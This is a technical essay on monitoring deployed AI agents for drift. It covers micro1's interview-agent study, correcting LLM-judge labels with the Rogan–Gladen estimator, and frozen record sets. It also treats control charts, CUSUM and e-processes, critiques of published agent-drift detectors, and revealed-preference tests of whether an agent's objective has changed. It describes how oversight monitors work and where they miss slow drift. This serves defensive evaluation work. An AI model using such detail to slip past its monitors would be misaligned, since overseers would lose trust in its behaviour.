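The paper also has ties to micro1, the firm it studies. Esposito is micro1's chief economist, according to *Mark Esposito*, his contributor profile at Tech Policy Press. *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), which he and Zhang wrote with micro1's founder, argues that AI will continue to need structured human evaluation, a view that favors micro1's business of supplying evaluators. These ties are a reason for caution about how much the agent improved. They matter less for the gap between reviewers, which comes from a simple comparison within batches. Zhang and Esposito also don't claim that evaluation caused the improvement.

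### How long a measurement lasts and how often to repeat it

Because the state keeps moving, an old measurement becomes less informative. If $P$ is the variance of the estimate just after a batch, the variance $s$ weeks later is $P + qs$. It reaches the square of a change that the operator cares about, $D$, after

$$s = \frac{D^2 - P}{q}$$

weeks. Zhang and Esposito estimate that the movement that micro1's change log doesn't account for has a standard deviation of 0.086 a week, so $q$ is about 0.0074. For $D$ they use 0.20, the largest change they saw around any release. Their forecasts imply that $P$ is about 0.003, which gives (0.04 − 0.003)/0.0074 = 5 weeks. After five weeks without a new batch, the firm could no longer tell whether a change that large had happened.

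The 95% interval for the five-week horizon runs from 1 to 21 weeks, because 14 batches are few for estimating a variance. Most of the unexplained movement came from a single jump in late May, and without it the data are consistent with no drift between releases. Other operators can apply the same calculation to their own data rather than adopt the five-week figure.

A related formula gives the best interval between batches. Let $h$ be the number of weeks between batches, $c$ the cost of one batch, and $\kappa$ the loss per week for each unit of variance in the estimate. The average weekly cost is

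$$\frac{c}{h} + \kappa\left(P + \frac{qh}{2}\right),$$

because the drift adds $qh/2$ to the variance on average between one batch and the next. If $P$ hardly depends on $h$, the cost is lowest at

$$h^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\kappa q}}.$$

Suppose a batch of 400 marked claims costs the invented insurer £4,000, and the true average mark moves each week by a random step with a standard deviation of 1 point, so $q = 1$. Managers estimate that relying on a figure 2 points wrong costs £2,000 a week. In the model, the loss grows with the square of the error, so $\kappa$ = 2,000/2² = 500. The best interval is $\sqrt{8{,}000/500}$ = 4 weeks. If the weekly steps were twice as large, $q$ would be 4 and the best interval would be 2 weeks.

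The formula holds when sampling noise is small compared with the drift between batches. If marks have a standard deviation of 10 points across claims, the average of a batch of 400 has a sampling variance of 10²/400 = 0.25, while four weeks of drift add a variance of 4, so the formula applies to the example. It comes from the economics of control charts and assumes that drift happens in random steps, which partly cancel out. A steady decline of 0.2 points a week adds only 0.04 to the mean squared weekly step but lowers marks by about 10 points in a year. For slow drift, it is therefore safer to treat $h^*$ as an upper limit.

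Most operators will find $\kappa$ hard to estimate. Zhang and Esposito didn't compute a best interval for micro1 because they knew neither $\kappa$ nor the cost of a batch there. It may be easier to start with an interval and calculate the $\kappa$ it implies. For the invented insurer, measuring every two weeks implies a $\kappa$ of 2,000, which means a 2-point error costs £8,000 a week, and managers can say whether that sounds right. If nobody would act on the results, $\kappa$ is zero and the measurement isn't worth paying for.

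### Labelling models

A labelling model, which researchers usually call an LLM judge, is also a rater, so switching to a new version means changing raters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of automated essay grading, found that an upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Averaging repeated calls to the same model made its scores more stable but no more accurate.

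A small change in a labelling model can greatly change the measured rate of a rare behaviour. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of other records that it leaves unflagged. Suppose a serious error occurs in 0.1% of the invented insurer's 10,000 weekly claims. The labelling model has a sensitivity of 80%, and an update lowers its specificity from 99.9% to 99.8%. The number of flagged claims then rises from about 18 to about 28 a week, although the number of real errors is still 10.

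| Invented insurer, per week | Before the update | After the update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claims with the error | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, flagged | 8 | 8 |
| False alarms | 10 | 20 |
| Flagged rate | 0.18% | 0.28% |

The flagged rate rises by more than half, although the agents make the same number of errors as before. The labelling model's overall accuracy hardly changes, from 99.9% to 99.8%. If the provider moved its traffic to the new version gradually over six months, the chart would show a smooth upward trend.

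The usual remedy is the earlier equation for false alarms, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For a flagged rate $p$, sensitivity $q_1$ and specificity $q_0$, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimated true rate as

$$\hat\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

After the update, the insurer would compute (0.0028 − 0.002)/0.798 = 0.1%, which is correct. If it still used the old specificity, it would get 0.23%, and its corrected figures would show a false trend.

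To estimate sensitivity and specificity, an operator needs a set of records that people have also labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that evaluations typically give no confidence intervals, and these can be very wide for rare behaviours. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to sort 65,704 pairs into similar and not similar, and checked the model on 164 pairs, a typical size for such a set. The model was right about 91 of the 94 dissimilar pairs, which gives a specificity of 96.8% with a Wilson interval of about 91% to 99%. That interval is tolerable for a common behaviour but too wide to be useful for one that occurs in one record in 1,000, because the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from ten to ninety times the behaviour's true rate.

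The correction breaks down in several other situations:

- The flagged rate is lower than the estimated false-alarm rate. The estimate then turns negative, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out. With a flagged rate of 0.15% and an estimated specificity of 99.8%, the insurer would get −0.06%.
- The labelling model is barely better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small. With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 90%, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of 1 percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of 10 points in the estimate.
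- The labelling model flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this happening with a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns in a deployed agent, and concludes that a flagged rate near zero is uninformative about the true rate.
- The system changes how its errors look. If the insurer's new agents write smoother explanations, the same labelling model may miss more of their mistakes, and sensitivity falls without any update. Only fresh human labels on current records would reveal this.

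A formula can't correct every change in how a model scores cases. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, gave old and new versions of three open models the same research proposals to score. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations, mostly because the whole scale shifted, which an operator can correct. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. It still wrote a specific justification for each score, so someone who read only its comments would not have noticed the problem. Zhang and Yang advise recalibrating after a simple shift, rescoring the old records if the new version ranks them differently, and not using a version that has stopped distinguishing between cases.

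### Changed definitions and logging

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks what American pupils can do, seemed to show a steep fall in reading between 1984 and 1986. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes an apparent drop among 9- and 17-year-olds but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds, an odd pattern for a real decline. Officials declined to publish the 1986 results. Zwick (1992) attributes the drop in part to changes in the assessment that had seemed minor. A later analysis, which advised "When measuring change, do not change the measure," concluded that the assessors had probably caused the drop by asking the 1984 questions in a different context (Education Week, 1990).

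Operators' logs have the same weakness. At micro1, interview tickets fell by 10% a month relative to technical-issue tickets, but by 23% relative to all the other categories. The second figure overstates the decline because the firm was still adding ticket categories, which enlarged the comparison group. The recording software also overwrote the first recording with a second when a candidate reconnected mid-interview. A reviewer would plausibly have marked the remaining recording as a failure by the agent, and Zhang and Esposito can't say how many of the critical failures arose this way.

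A new definition usually causes a sudden step, which is easy to spot, but it looks like slow drift when an operator introduces it gradually. Suppose the invented insurer used to count a referral when an agent sent a claim to a handler, and now counts it when the handler opens the file. Agents take back 60 of the 1,200 referred claims before anyone opens them, so the referral rate falls from 12% to 11.4%. If the insurer switches one of its twelve equally large claim types to the new definition each month, the rate falls by 0.05 percentage points a month for a year, and no single month looks unusual.

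### Frozen records, overlap and a change log

The best protection is to keep a fixed set of records and measure them again at intervals. If an operator relabels a fixed set of old claims and the labels come out differently, the difference must come from the instrument, because the agents finished with those claims long ago. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses this idea to find the cause of an alarm. A labelling model scores live traffic and, at regular intervals, also rescores an item from a fixed set that people have labelled. If its scores on the fixed set move away from the human labels before the live scores trigger an alarm, or soon after, the method attributes the alarm to the labelling model and not the product. In tests with an unannounced switch between two Gemini models, it identified the cause in all 60 runs. With a stricter scoring prompt, it was right in 110 of 120. If the model rescores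 the fixed items too rarely, the live alarm goes off long before there is enough evidence that the labelling model has changed.

How many records to freeze depends on what the operator measures. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 20 essays were enough to catch four of five version shifts, and Zhang and Yang propose about 200 calls. Measuring rare behaviours takes far more. To detect the drop from 99.9% to 99.8% specificity, the invented insurer would have to freeze about a week's claims, 10,000 in all, and run both versions of the labelling model on them. The old version would flag 18 and the new one 28. If the ten extra flags were the only differences, the probability of all ten going the same way by chance would be about 1 in 500. For this comparison, people would need to label only the claims on which the versions disagree.

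The frozen records should be a random sample of real ones. Zhang and Yang found that their new Gemma model was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than the old one on a purpose-built set, but only 0.11 stricter on ordinary proposals, a difference that could have been due to chance. An operator that used the 0.30 figure to correct its whole series would have overcorrected.

Frozen claims also help check human raters. If the insurer mixes twenty unmarked claims from last year into each month's pile, it can see whether its handlers have all become more lenient. Having handlers rate some of the same claims can't reveal this, because they would still agree with each other. The insurer should remove dates and other clues, and avoid reusing claims that handlers might remember.

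Relabelling has to happen while both instruments are still available. The essay-grading researchers lost access to one model version mid-study when its provider restricted it. An operator should run the old and new versions side by side for several weeks before switching, and should keep at least one experienced rater on every batch when new raters join. A provider can also change a model without renaming it, so the operator should relabel the frozen set on a schedule too, such as monthly. New kinds of cases will eventually make the set unrepresentative. The American analysts recommended using new questions for long-term trends only after they had appeared in two consecutive assessments, and operators can do the same with new records.

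Finally, someone has to record what changed and when. The largest jump in micro1's adjusted index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last production release, and nothing in the change log explains it. That log came from the code repository, so it omitted settings stored elsewhere and any changes made by the model's vendor. It also gave the dates when engineers changed the code, which may differ from the dates when those changes reached candidates. The invented insurer's log should record when each change first affected claims. It should cover the measuring instruments as well as the agents: labelling models and their prompts, handlers who join or leave, new ticket categories, and every edit to the definition of a referral.

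## Detecting a slow trend in noisy data

An indicator moves from week to week by chance even when the log, the definitions and the raters stay the same. A detector is a rule for deciding when a movement is too large or too persistent to attribute to chance. Two figures describe how well it works: the false-alarm interval, which is the average time between alarms when nothing has changed, and the delay, which is the time from the start of a real change to the first alarm. Accepting more false alarms can shorten the delay, so delays are comparable only between detectors with similar false-alarm intervals.

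Most of the methods come from factories, where engineers have used them for about a century to notice when a machine goes out of adjustment. Textbooks usually rate detectors on a sudden step to a new level. Bissell (1984), in *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend*, pointed out that a genuine alarm may instead come from a gradual change, and calculated how some well-known methods perform in that case. (The random-step model of micro1's interview agent estimates the current level of an indicator, whereas a detector decides whether that level has left the baseline.)

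### One week at a time

Suppose the invented insurer's referral rate starts from its usual 12% and falls by 0.02 percentage points a week, or two claims. The expected rate in week $t$ is $12 - 0.02t$, which comes to about 11% after a year. If claims are independent, the standard error of one week's rate is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{10{,}000}} = 0.00325,$$

or 0.325 percentage points. It is convenient to express each week's rate $r_t$ as a shortfall from the baseline in standard errors:

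$$z_t = \frac{12 - r_t}{0.325}.$$

In these units the drift is 0.02/0.325 = 0.0615 a week.

A rolling baseline of the previous four weeks will almost never reveal the trend. The expected gap between the current week and the baseline stays at 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05 points, and the standard error of the difference is $0.325\sqrt{1 + 1/4} = 0.363$ points, so the gap is 0.14 standard errors in both week 5 and week 500. An alarm set at three standard errors would go off in 0.30% of weeks, compared with 0.27% if nothing were changing.

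The single-period control chart, which Walter Shewhart developed in the 1920s, compares each week with the fixed baseline and raises an alarm if $z_t$ is above 3 or below −3. With a known baseline and independent weeks it gives a false alarm every 370 weeks, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter. The chart remembers nothing except the baseline, so each week has to look alarming by itself. At the invented insurer, the chance of an alarm is 0.3% in week 1, about 4% in week 20 and 9% in week 27. If $p_t$ is that chance in week $t$, the chance of at least one alarm by week $T$ is

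$$1 - \prod_{t=1}^{T}(1 - p_t),$$

which first passes one half in week 27. By then the expected rate is 11.46%. The average first alarm comes slightly earlier, in week 26.

Engineers often add "runs rules", which use recent points as well as the latest one. One rule raises an alarm when four of the last five points lie far from the center line on the same side. According to the textbook chapter, extra rules greatly increase false alarms, so a fair comparison needs wider limits to compensate. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (Aerne, Champ and Rigdon, 1991) compares several methods when the mean changes steadily. Knoth's manual page for a statistics program, *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules*, reprints the figures. An ARL, or average run length, is the average time to an alarm. At the insurer's rate of drift, the plain chart with slightly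 wider limits takes an average of about 27 weeks to raise an alarm, and the four-of-five rule takes about 22.

### Adding up the evidence

A moving average with exponential weights, known as an EWMA, lets the chart remember further back. S. W. Roberts proposed it in 1959. Each week it mixes the new value with the old average:

$$m_t = \lambda z_t + (1-\lambda)\,m_{t-1}, \qquad m_0 = 0.$$

A weight of $\lambda = 0.133$ puts about three quarters of the total weight on the last ten weeks. Averaging reduces the noise, so the alarm limit can be much tighter. When nothing changes, the long-run standard deviation of $m_t$ is $\sqrt{\lambda/(2-\lambda)} = 0.27$. Aerne and colleagues set the limit at 2.856 of these standard deviations, which at the insurer means an alarm when the weighted average falls below 11.75%. The insurer still compares the average with a fixed baseline of 12%.

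With that setting, the first alarm comes after an average of 18.5 weeks at a drift of 0.056 standard errors a week and 15.5 weeks at 0.075, according to figures reprinted in Knoth's *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*. The insurer's drift lies between the two, so its first alarm would come, on average, in week 17 or 18.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total of the shortfalls:

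$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - k), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Subtracting the allowance $k$ every week pulls the total back towards zero while the rate stays at the baseline. The chart remembers everything since the total was last zero and forgets whatever came before. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of lecture slides, explains that the best $k$ for catching a sudden step is half the size of the step. The example uses $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8.01$, which suits a step of half a standard error, or 0.16 points.

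The slides also give an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the false-alarm interval of a sum that watches one direction:

$$\text{ARL}_0 \approx \frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)} - 2k(h+1.166) - 1}{2k^2}.$$

For these settings it gives 742 weeks between false alarms. A second sum for detecting a rise gives false alarms at the same rate, so the pair gives one every 371 weeks, the same as the single-week chart. An insurer that cared only about a fall could run one sum and lower $h$ to 6.71 to keep the 371-week interval.

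Without noise, the total would rise above zero in week 5, when the shortfall first exceeds 0.25, and pass 8.01 in week 20. Noise makes the first alarm earlier on average, because the reset to zero cuts off runs of high weeks while runs of low weeks count in full. For $k = 0.25$ and $h = 8$, Gan calculated in 1992 that the average first alarm comes after 21.4 weeks at a drift of 0.05 and after 15.0 weeks at 0.10. Knoth reproduces these figures, which include one week before the drift begins, in *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*. At the insurer's drift of 0.0615, the average first alarm therefore comes in about week 18, when the referral rate is 11.64%.

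| Detector | What it remembers | False alarm every | Average first alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-week chart, limits at 3 | Only the baseline | 370 weeks | Week 26 |
| Single-week chart with the four-of-five rule | The last five weeks | 465 weeks | Week 22 |
| Weighted average, $\lambda = 0.133$ | Mostly the last ten weeks | 465 weeks | Week 17 or 18 |
| Cumulative sums, $k = 0.25$, $h = 8.01$ | Everything since the last zero | 371 weeks | Week 18 |

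Using many weeks of data instead of one detects the drift about eight weeks sooner, and further refinements make little difference. Zou, Liu and Wang calculated average detection times with a false alarm every 1,730 weeks, and Knoth's page on cumulative sums reprints them. A drift of 0.05 takes 22.6 weeks to detect with $k = 0.25$, 21.6 with $k = 0.5$ and 22.7 with $k = 0.75$. A small $k$ helps more when the drift is ten times slower, with detection times of 87, 99 and 112 weeks for the same three values.

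Elaborate versions of these methods have a mixed record. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) re-examined proposals to add runs rules to cumulative sums and weighted averages, and found that a standard cumulative sum beat every version with added rules once the alarm limits were corrected. *Run Length Comparisons of Shewhart X Charts and Most Powerful Tests* found that charts built on tests designed for a shift or trend did almost exactly as well as simple charts without extra rules. However, *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes subject to drifts* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) found an advantage for a chart that fits a linear trend, at least when the operator wants false alarms to be extremely rare. For most operators, a standard cumulative sum or weighted average is good enough, and colleagues can check the arithmetic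 in a spreadsheet.

The single-week chart is still worth keeping because it detects large, sudden shifts sooner. It takes 2.0 weeks on average to detect a sudden shift of three standard errors, compared with 2.6 weeks for a cumulative sum with $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$. For a shift of half a standard error, the single-week chart takes 155 weeks on average and the cumulative sum takes 38. According to the textbook chapter, people often run both charts together for this reason.

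Volume matters more than the choice of chart. An insurer with 100 claims a week has a standard error of 3.25 points, ten times as large, so the same fall of 0.02 points is a drift of only 0.006 a week. The cumulative sum would take about 67 weeks to find it, by which time the rate would have fallen by 1.3 points. (With 12 referrals a week, the normal approximation behind these figures is rough.)

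### Fitting a line

A slope test asks directly whether the rate is falling. The analyst fits a straight line to $n$ weeks of data by least squares and divides the slope by its standard error, which is

$$\text{SE}(\hat b) = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{12}{n(n^2-1)}}.$$

At the invented insurer, the standard error of the slope is 0.024 points a week after 13 weeks, which is larger than the trend. It falls to 0.0085 after 26 weeks and 0.0030 after 52. The expected slope reaches three standard errors in week 31. If the baseline of 12% is reliably known, the analyst can fix the start of the line there and estimate only the slope, which is then expected to reach three standard errors in week 19, about twelve weeks earlier.

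The slope test uses every week since the analyst's starting point and gives the most weight to both ends of the period, so a few odd weeks at the end can tilt the line. *Comparison of Linear Trend on Control Charts* (Cho and Hyeong Lee, 2002) found in simulations that least squares generally estimated trends well, but recommended exponential weights when extreme values are common. Trend estimates from cumulative sums were the most sensitive to outliers.

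A fitted slope is also useful after another chart raises an alarm, since the alarm gives little information about how fast the rate is falling. In week 18, a line fitted from the known baseline would estimate the insurer's slope with a margin of error of 0.014 points a week, so the estimate for a true fall of 0.02 could be anywhere between 0.006 and 0.034. Estimates made just after an alarm also tend to be too steep, because an alarm is most likely when chance has exaggerated the trend.

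### Looking every week

Ordinary significance tests assume that the analyst chose the test date in advance. A dashboard makes it easy to test every week and stop when the result is significant. Suppose the insurer compares the average of all weeks since the baseline with 12%, using a test that has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it repeats the test every week, the chance of at least one false alarm is about a third after a year and approaches 100% if the testing continues indefinitely.

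Control charts deal with this by stating an interval between false alarms. That is a weaker promise than it sounds, since a chart with an average interval of 370 weeks still has a 13% chance of a false alarm within a year. An e-process offers a stricter guarantee. Each week it multiplies the evidence so far by a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the week's result would be after a fall and without one:

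$$E_t = E_{t-1} \times e^{\delta z_t - \delta^2/2}, \qquad E_0 = 1.$$

Here $\delta$ is the size of the fall the insurer chooses to look for. With $\delta = 0.5$, a week at exactly 12% multiplies the evidence by 0.88, and a week one standard error below it multiplies the evidence by 1.45. When nothing has changed, the multiplier averages exactly 1, whatever happened in earlier weeks. The chance of $E_t$ ever reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, by a theorem Jean Ville proved in 1939. The insurer can check the evidence as often as it likes, and stop or continue for any reason, without weakening that guarantee.

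If the referral rate starts to fall as soon as monitoring starts, the expected logarithm of $E_t$ passes $\log 20$ in week 18, about when the cumulative sum gives its alarm. But $E_t$ also stores evidence of stability. After a stable year it would typically be about 0.0015, and the same fall would then take about 29 weeks to detect. A restarting version avoids this problem:

$$R_t = (1 + R_{t-1}) \times e^{\delta z_t - \delta^2/2}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

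$R_t$ adds up the evidence for a change starting in each past week, so a long stable period cannot outweigh recent evidence. When nothing has changed, $R_t$ grows by 1 a week on average, so setting the alarm at 370 gives an average of at least 370 weeks between false alarms. $R_t$ behaves similarly to a cumulative sum with $k = \delta/2$. This method does not keep the fixed 5% limit on the chance of ever giving a false alarm, because no detector can do that and also stay equally sensitive to new changes over time.

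E-processes protect only against the false alarms that come from checking the data repeatedly. The multiplier averages 1 only if the baseline, the standard error and the assumption that weeks are independent are all correct.

### What breaks the calculation

Claims often arrive in groups. One storm can bring hundreds of similar claims, and a few difficult ones may keep the agents referring cases for weeks. This makes the weekly rate vary more than the formula for independent claims predicts. If the rate's true standard deviation were 0.45 points and the insurer still used 0.325, the three-sigma chart would give a false alarm every 33 weeks instead of every 370. The insurer should therefore estimate the variation from the baseline weeks.

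Correlation between neighbouring weeks also makes false alarms more frequent, because one high or low week tends to follow another. In an example from Bourazas, a cumulative sum chart designed to give a false alarm every 200 observations on average gives one every 38 if each value carries over half of the previous one's deviation from the mean. The standard remedy is to predict each week from the one before and apply the chart to the prediction errors.

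This remedy restores the false-alarm interval but makes slow drift harder to detect. When half of each deviation carries over, the prediction accounts for about half of any lasting shortfall but reduces the noise by only 13%. The insurer's drift would measure 0.036 standard errors a week instead of 0.0615, and the alarm would sound around week 24 instead of week 18.

Seasonal variation can look like a trend for months. If the referral rate varies by half a point either side of its average over the year, it could move by 0.06 points a week in autumn or spring, three times as fast as the drift. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes any seasonal pattern that repeats each year. The drift adds up to 1.04 points over that year, and the standard error of the difference between two quarterly averages is 0.13 points, so the change would be obvious. But the insurer has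 to wait a year for the first comparison, and it can't tell from one year of data which movements will recur. Many AI agents don't stay in service that long without a major change.

Testing many indicators multiplies the false alarms. If the insurer tracks twenty independent indicators, each with an interval of 370 weeks between false alarms, it will get one about every 18 weeks, or nearly three a year. To restore the overall interval to 370 weeks, each indicator needs an interval of 7,400 weeks. Siegmund's formula gives a limit of $h = 13.9$ for the cumulative sums, which delays the alarm for the falling referral rate from week 18 to about week 24. That delay is modest given the twentyfold reduction in false alarms, but an operator with quick and cheap follow-up checks may prefer to keep the lower limit.

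Indicators are rarely independent, but their e-processes can still be averaged. The average is an e-process however strongly the indicators depend on each other, provided that each multiplier averages 1 given everything that happened before. An average of 20 is enough for an alarm at the 5% level. With twenty indicators, one can reach that by itself with a value of 400, or several can contribute smaller amounts.

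All of these figures depend on knowing the 12% baseline exactly. The insurer has to estimate it, and a cumulative sum adds any error in the estimate again every week. A baseline estimated from 26 weeks of data has a standard error of 0.064 points, or about 0.2 weekly standard errors. If the estimate is too high by that amount, every later week will seem slightly low, which uses up most of the 0.25 allowance and leads to a false alarm about every 120 weeks. A year of baseline data reduces the likely error, but an estimate one standard error too high would still shorten the interval between false alarms to about 190 weeks.

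The rate may also have been falling during the baseline period. The baseline average is then higher than the rate when monitoring starts, so an alarm comes quickly, but people will look for a cause in the wrong months and underestimate the total change since deployment. If an analyst notices the baseline trend and subtracts it as normal, the later data will fit the projected decline and the monitoring will not detect the drift at all.

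The insurer should therefore run a slope test on the baseline before adopting it, though the test often misses a slow trend in a short baseline. At a significance level of 5%, the test has about a 13% chance of detecting a fall of 0.02 points a week in 13 weeks of data, and about a 65% chance in 26 weeks. With 52 weeks, it is almost certain to detect the fall.

### Testing a detector on old records

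Real data break these assumptions to an unknown extent, so an operator should test its detector on its own records. It can do this by adding a drift of known size to old data and measuring how long the detector takes to find it.

At the invented insurer, an analyst can take a year of past claims and change a random share of the referrals into claims that the agents settled themselves. In week $t$ of the artificial drift, the share is $0.02t/12$, which is 2 claims in the first week and 36 in week 18. The rest of the records stay the same, including the effects of storms, seasons and sick leave. The analyst repeats this with many starting weeks and several speeds of drift, then runs the detector on the untouched records to count false alarms. The analyst should choose $k$ and $h$ on one part of the records and report results from another, because it is easy to find settings that work well on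 data already seen.

Gan's figures show roughly what delays to expect from the cumulative sum if the weeks are independent and the baseline is right.

| Fall in points per week | Average first alarm | Total fall by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.003 | Week 51 | 0.17 points |
| 0.007 | Week 34 | 0.22 points |
| 0.016 | Week 20 | 0.33 points |
| 0.033 | Week 14 | 0.46 points |
| 0.163 | Week 6 | 0.97 points |

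Slower drifts take longer to detect, but they have grown less by the time the detector finds them. If the delays on real records are much longer than the formula predicts, the noise is worse than the formula assumes. The spread of the delays matters as well as the average, and so does the share of artificial drifts that the detector does not find within a year.

False alarms are harder to measure than delays because detectors are designed to make them rare. A detector that gives none in $n$ weeks could have a false-alarm rate as high as about $3/n$ a week. One year without a false alarm is compatible with one every 17 weeks, and it would take 1,110 weeks without one, or 21 years, to show directly that the average interval between them is at least 370 weeks. The insurer could pool its twelve claim types over two years, which gives 1,248 weekly results, although these contain less information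 if the same storms affect several types. It could also build long artificial histories by drawing blocks of, say, eight consecutive weeks from the records, because shuffling single weeks would destroy the correlation between weeks that causes many of the false alarms.

Such a test covers only the kinds of change the analyst thought to add. Real drift can speed up, stall or affect only one kind of claim. An operator can simulate some of these patterns, but a method that detects straight-line drift well may not detect other kinds.

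### Two papers on agent drift

Rath and the paper *Recursive Governance* both propose detectors for drift in AI agents and report results that look impressive. Neither reports both the detection delay after a known start of drift and a measured false-alarm rate on real records.

Rath simulated 847 workflows in which agents generate reports, analyse companies or check transactions for compliance. The workflows ranged from 5 to 1,847 interactions, with a median of 127. The stability index fell below 0.85, which Rath calls "detectable" drift, after a median of 73 interactions. But the alarm threshold is lower, at 0.75, and Rath doesn't report how long an alarm takes after the drift begins or how often stable agents set one off. An alarm requires three windows of 50 interactions. If these don't overlap, they take up 150 interactions after the 20 that form the baseline, which is more than the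 median workflow contains. The baseline also adds error, because an average over 20 interactions is about 1.6 times as noisy as an average over 50.

The paper also reports that drifted systems completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed 0.98 human interventions per task, compared with 0.31. The second comparison is partly circular, because the index used to classify systems as drifted or stable includes the rate of human intervention. More fundamentally, both differences depend on how Rath programmed the simulated agents to deteriorate.

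Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, want to catch agents whose decisions look stable while their reasons change, such as an agent that keeps approving 73% of credit applications but on different grounds. Their detector converts the agent's written reasoning into embeddings. It averages the embeddings from a validated sample into a fixed baseline $g$, averages the most recent ones into $p_t$, and measures the difference in direction:

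$$D_t = 1 - \frac{g \cdot p_t}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert p_t\rVert}.$$

Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, so they treat a large change in it as a reason for review.

The test used an invented inventory of 17 agents and artificial embeddings, with no language model. Seven agents were given drift, and the detector put all seven in its most serious category and flagged none of the other ten. The separation was this clean because the drift was so large. The seven scored between 3.3 and 8.3 times the alarm threshold, and 1.5 times was enough for the most serious category. Each agent has only one result, from a window of 100 recent runs, so the test doesn't show how long the detector would take to detect a slow drift, which would begin far below the threshold.

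Ten stable agents are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate, because even with no false alarms among them, the true rate could be as high as 26%. Narayanan and Nagaraj set the thresholds to flag 5%, 1% or 10% of stable windows by mistake, depending on how risky the agent is. At those rates, the chance of no false alarms among these ten agents is about 55%, so a repeat with new random numbers could easily produce a false alarm. If all 17 agents in the inventory were stable, the same rates would give almost one false alarm per monitoring period. The first flag leads only to a human review, which limits the consequences of a mistake, but reviewers would see many false alarms.

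A detector's threshold must be calibrated with the same sample sizes used in monitoring. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's paper, the detector for the riskiest agents compares a baseline of 500 samples with a window of 100. One common method estimates normal variation by splitting the 500 into halves and comparing them. The variance of the live comparison is proportional to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012, but for two halves it is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008. The threshold is therefore too low, and about 90% of stable agents in this group exceeded it, instead of the intended 5%. Drawing random samples of 500 and 100 corrected the problem. Narayanan and Nagaraj warn that the corrected threshold may still be too optimistic for real data, where successive runs are correlated and inputs drift slowly.

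Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026) are more cautious about their related proposal in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*. They measure how much each message in a conversation shapes the next, using 2,171 dialogues between people, 58 between a person and a language model, and eight between language models. When they replaced responses with ones from other turns, the measured influence fell by 87% to 92%, so the measure responds when the connection between messages is broken. They state that they did not test an alarm threshold, false-alarm rate or detection delay, and that their method is not yet a validated detector.

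Adding slow drift to old records would be a sensible next test for all three proposals, and operators that store their agents' traces could run it. Even a detector that passes can detect only that an indicator has moved. Determining whether the system now pursues a different objective needs a different kind of test.

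## Testing whether the objective itself has changed

An alarm on the invented insurer's referral rate shows that the agents' behaviour has changed. They may be pursuing a new objective, or the old one under new conditions. One set of preferences about comfort, cost and exercise can explain why a commuter cycles in summer and drives in winter. A test of the objective therefore has to determine whether any single objective explains the agents' choices before and after the alarm.

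Outcome measures can't settle this, because many objectives lead to the same outcomes. Choices sometimes can, if the system has faced different trade-offs.

### The revealed-preference test

Economists developed such a test for shoppers. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, they show that they consider the first at least as good. Samuelson introduced this basic rule in 1938, Afriat proved the central theorem in 1967, and Varian worked out practical testing procedures in 1982 (*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, 2026).

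Suppose the invented insurer gives its agents 9 computing credits per claim to spend on speed and thoroughness. In January, a unit of speed costs 1 credit and a unit of thoroughness costs 2. The agents choose 1 unit of speed and 4 of thoroughness, which uses all 9 credits (1 × 1 + 2 × 4 = 9). By December, speed costs 2 credits and thoroughness costs 1. The agents now choose 4 units of speed and 1 of thoroughness, which again uses all 9 credits (2 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 9).

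At January's costs, the December choice would have cost 4 + 2 = 6 credits. The agents could have chosen it with 3 credits to spare, but didn't. At December's costs, the January choice would also have cost 6. Each choice was affordable when the agents made the other, so January's data imply that they preferred the January choice, and December's data imply the reverse. No single objective that values both goods fits both months.

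Write $p_t$ for the costs in period $t$ and $x_t$ for the amounts chosen. Afriat proved that some objective under which more is always better explains all the choices if and only if there are numbers $u_t$ and $\lambda_t > 0$ such that, for every pair of periods $s$ and $t$,

$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

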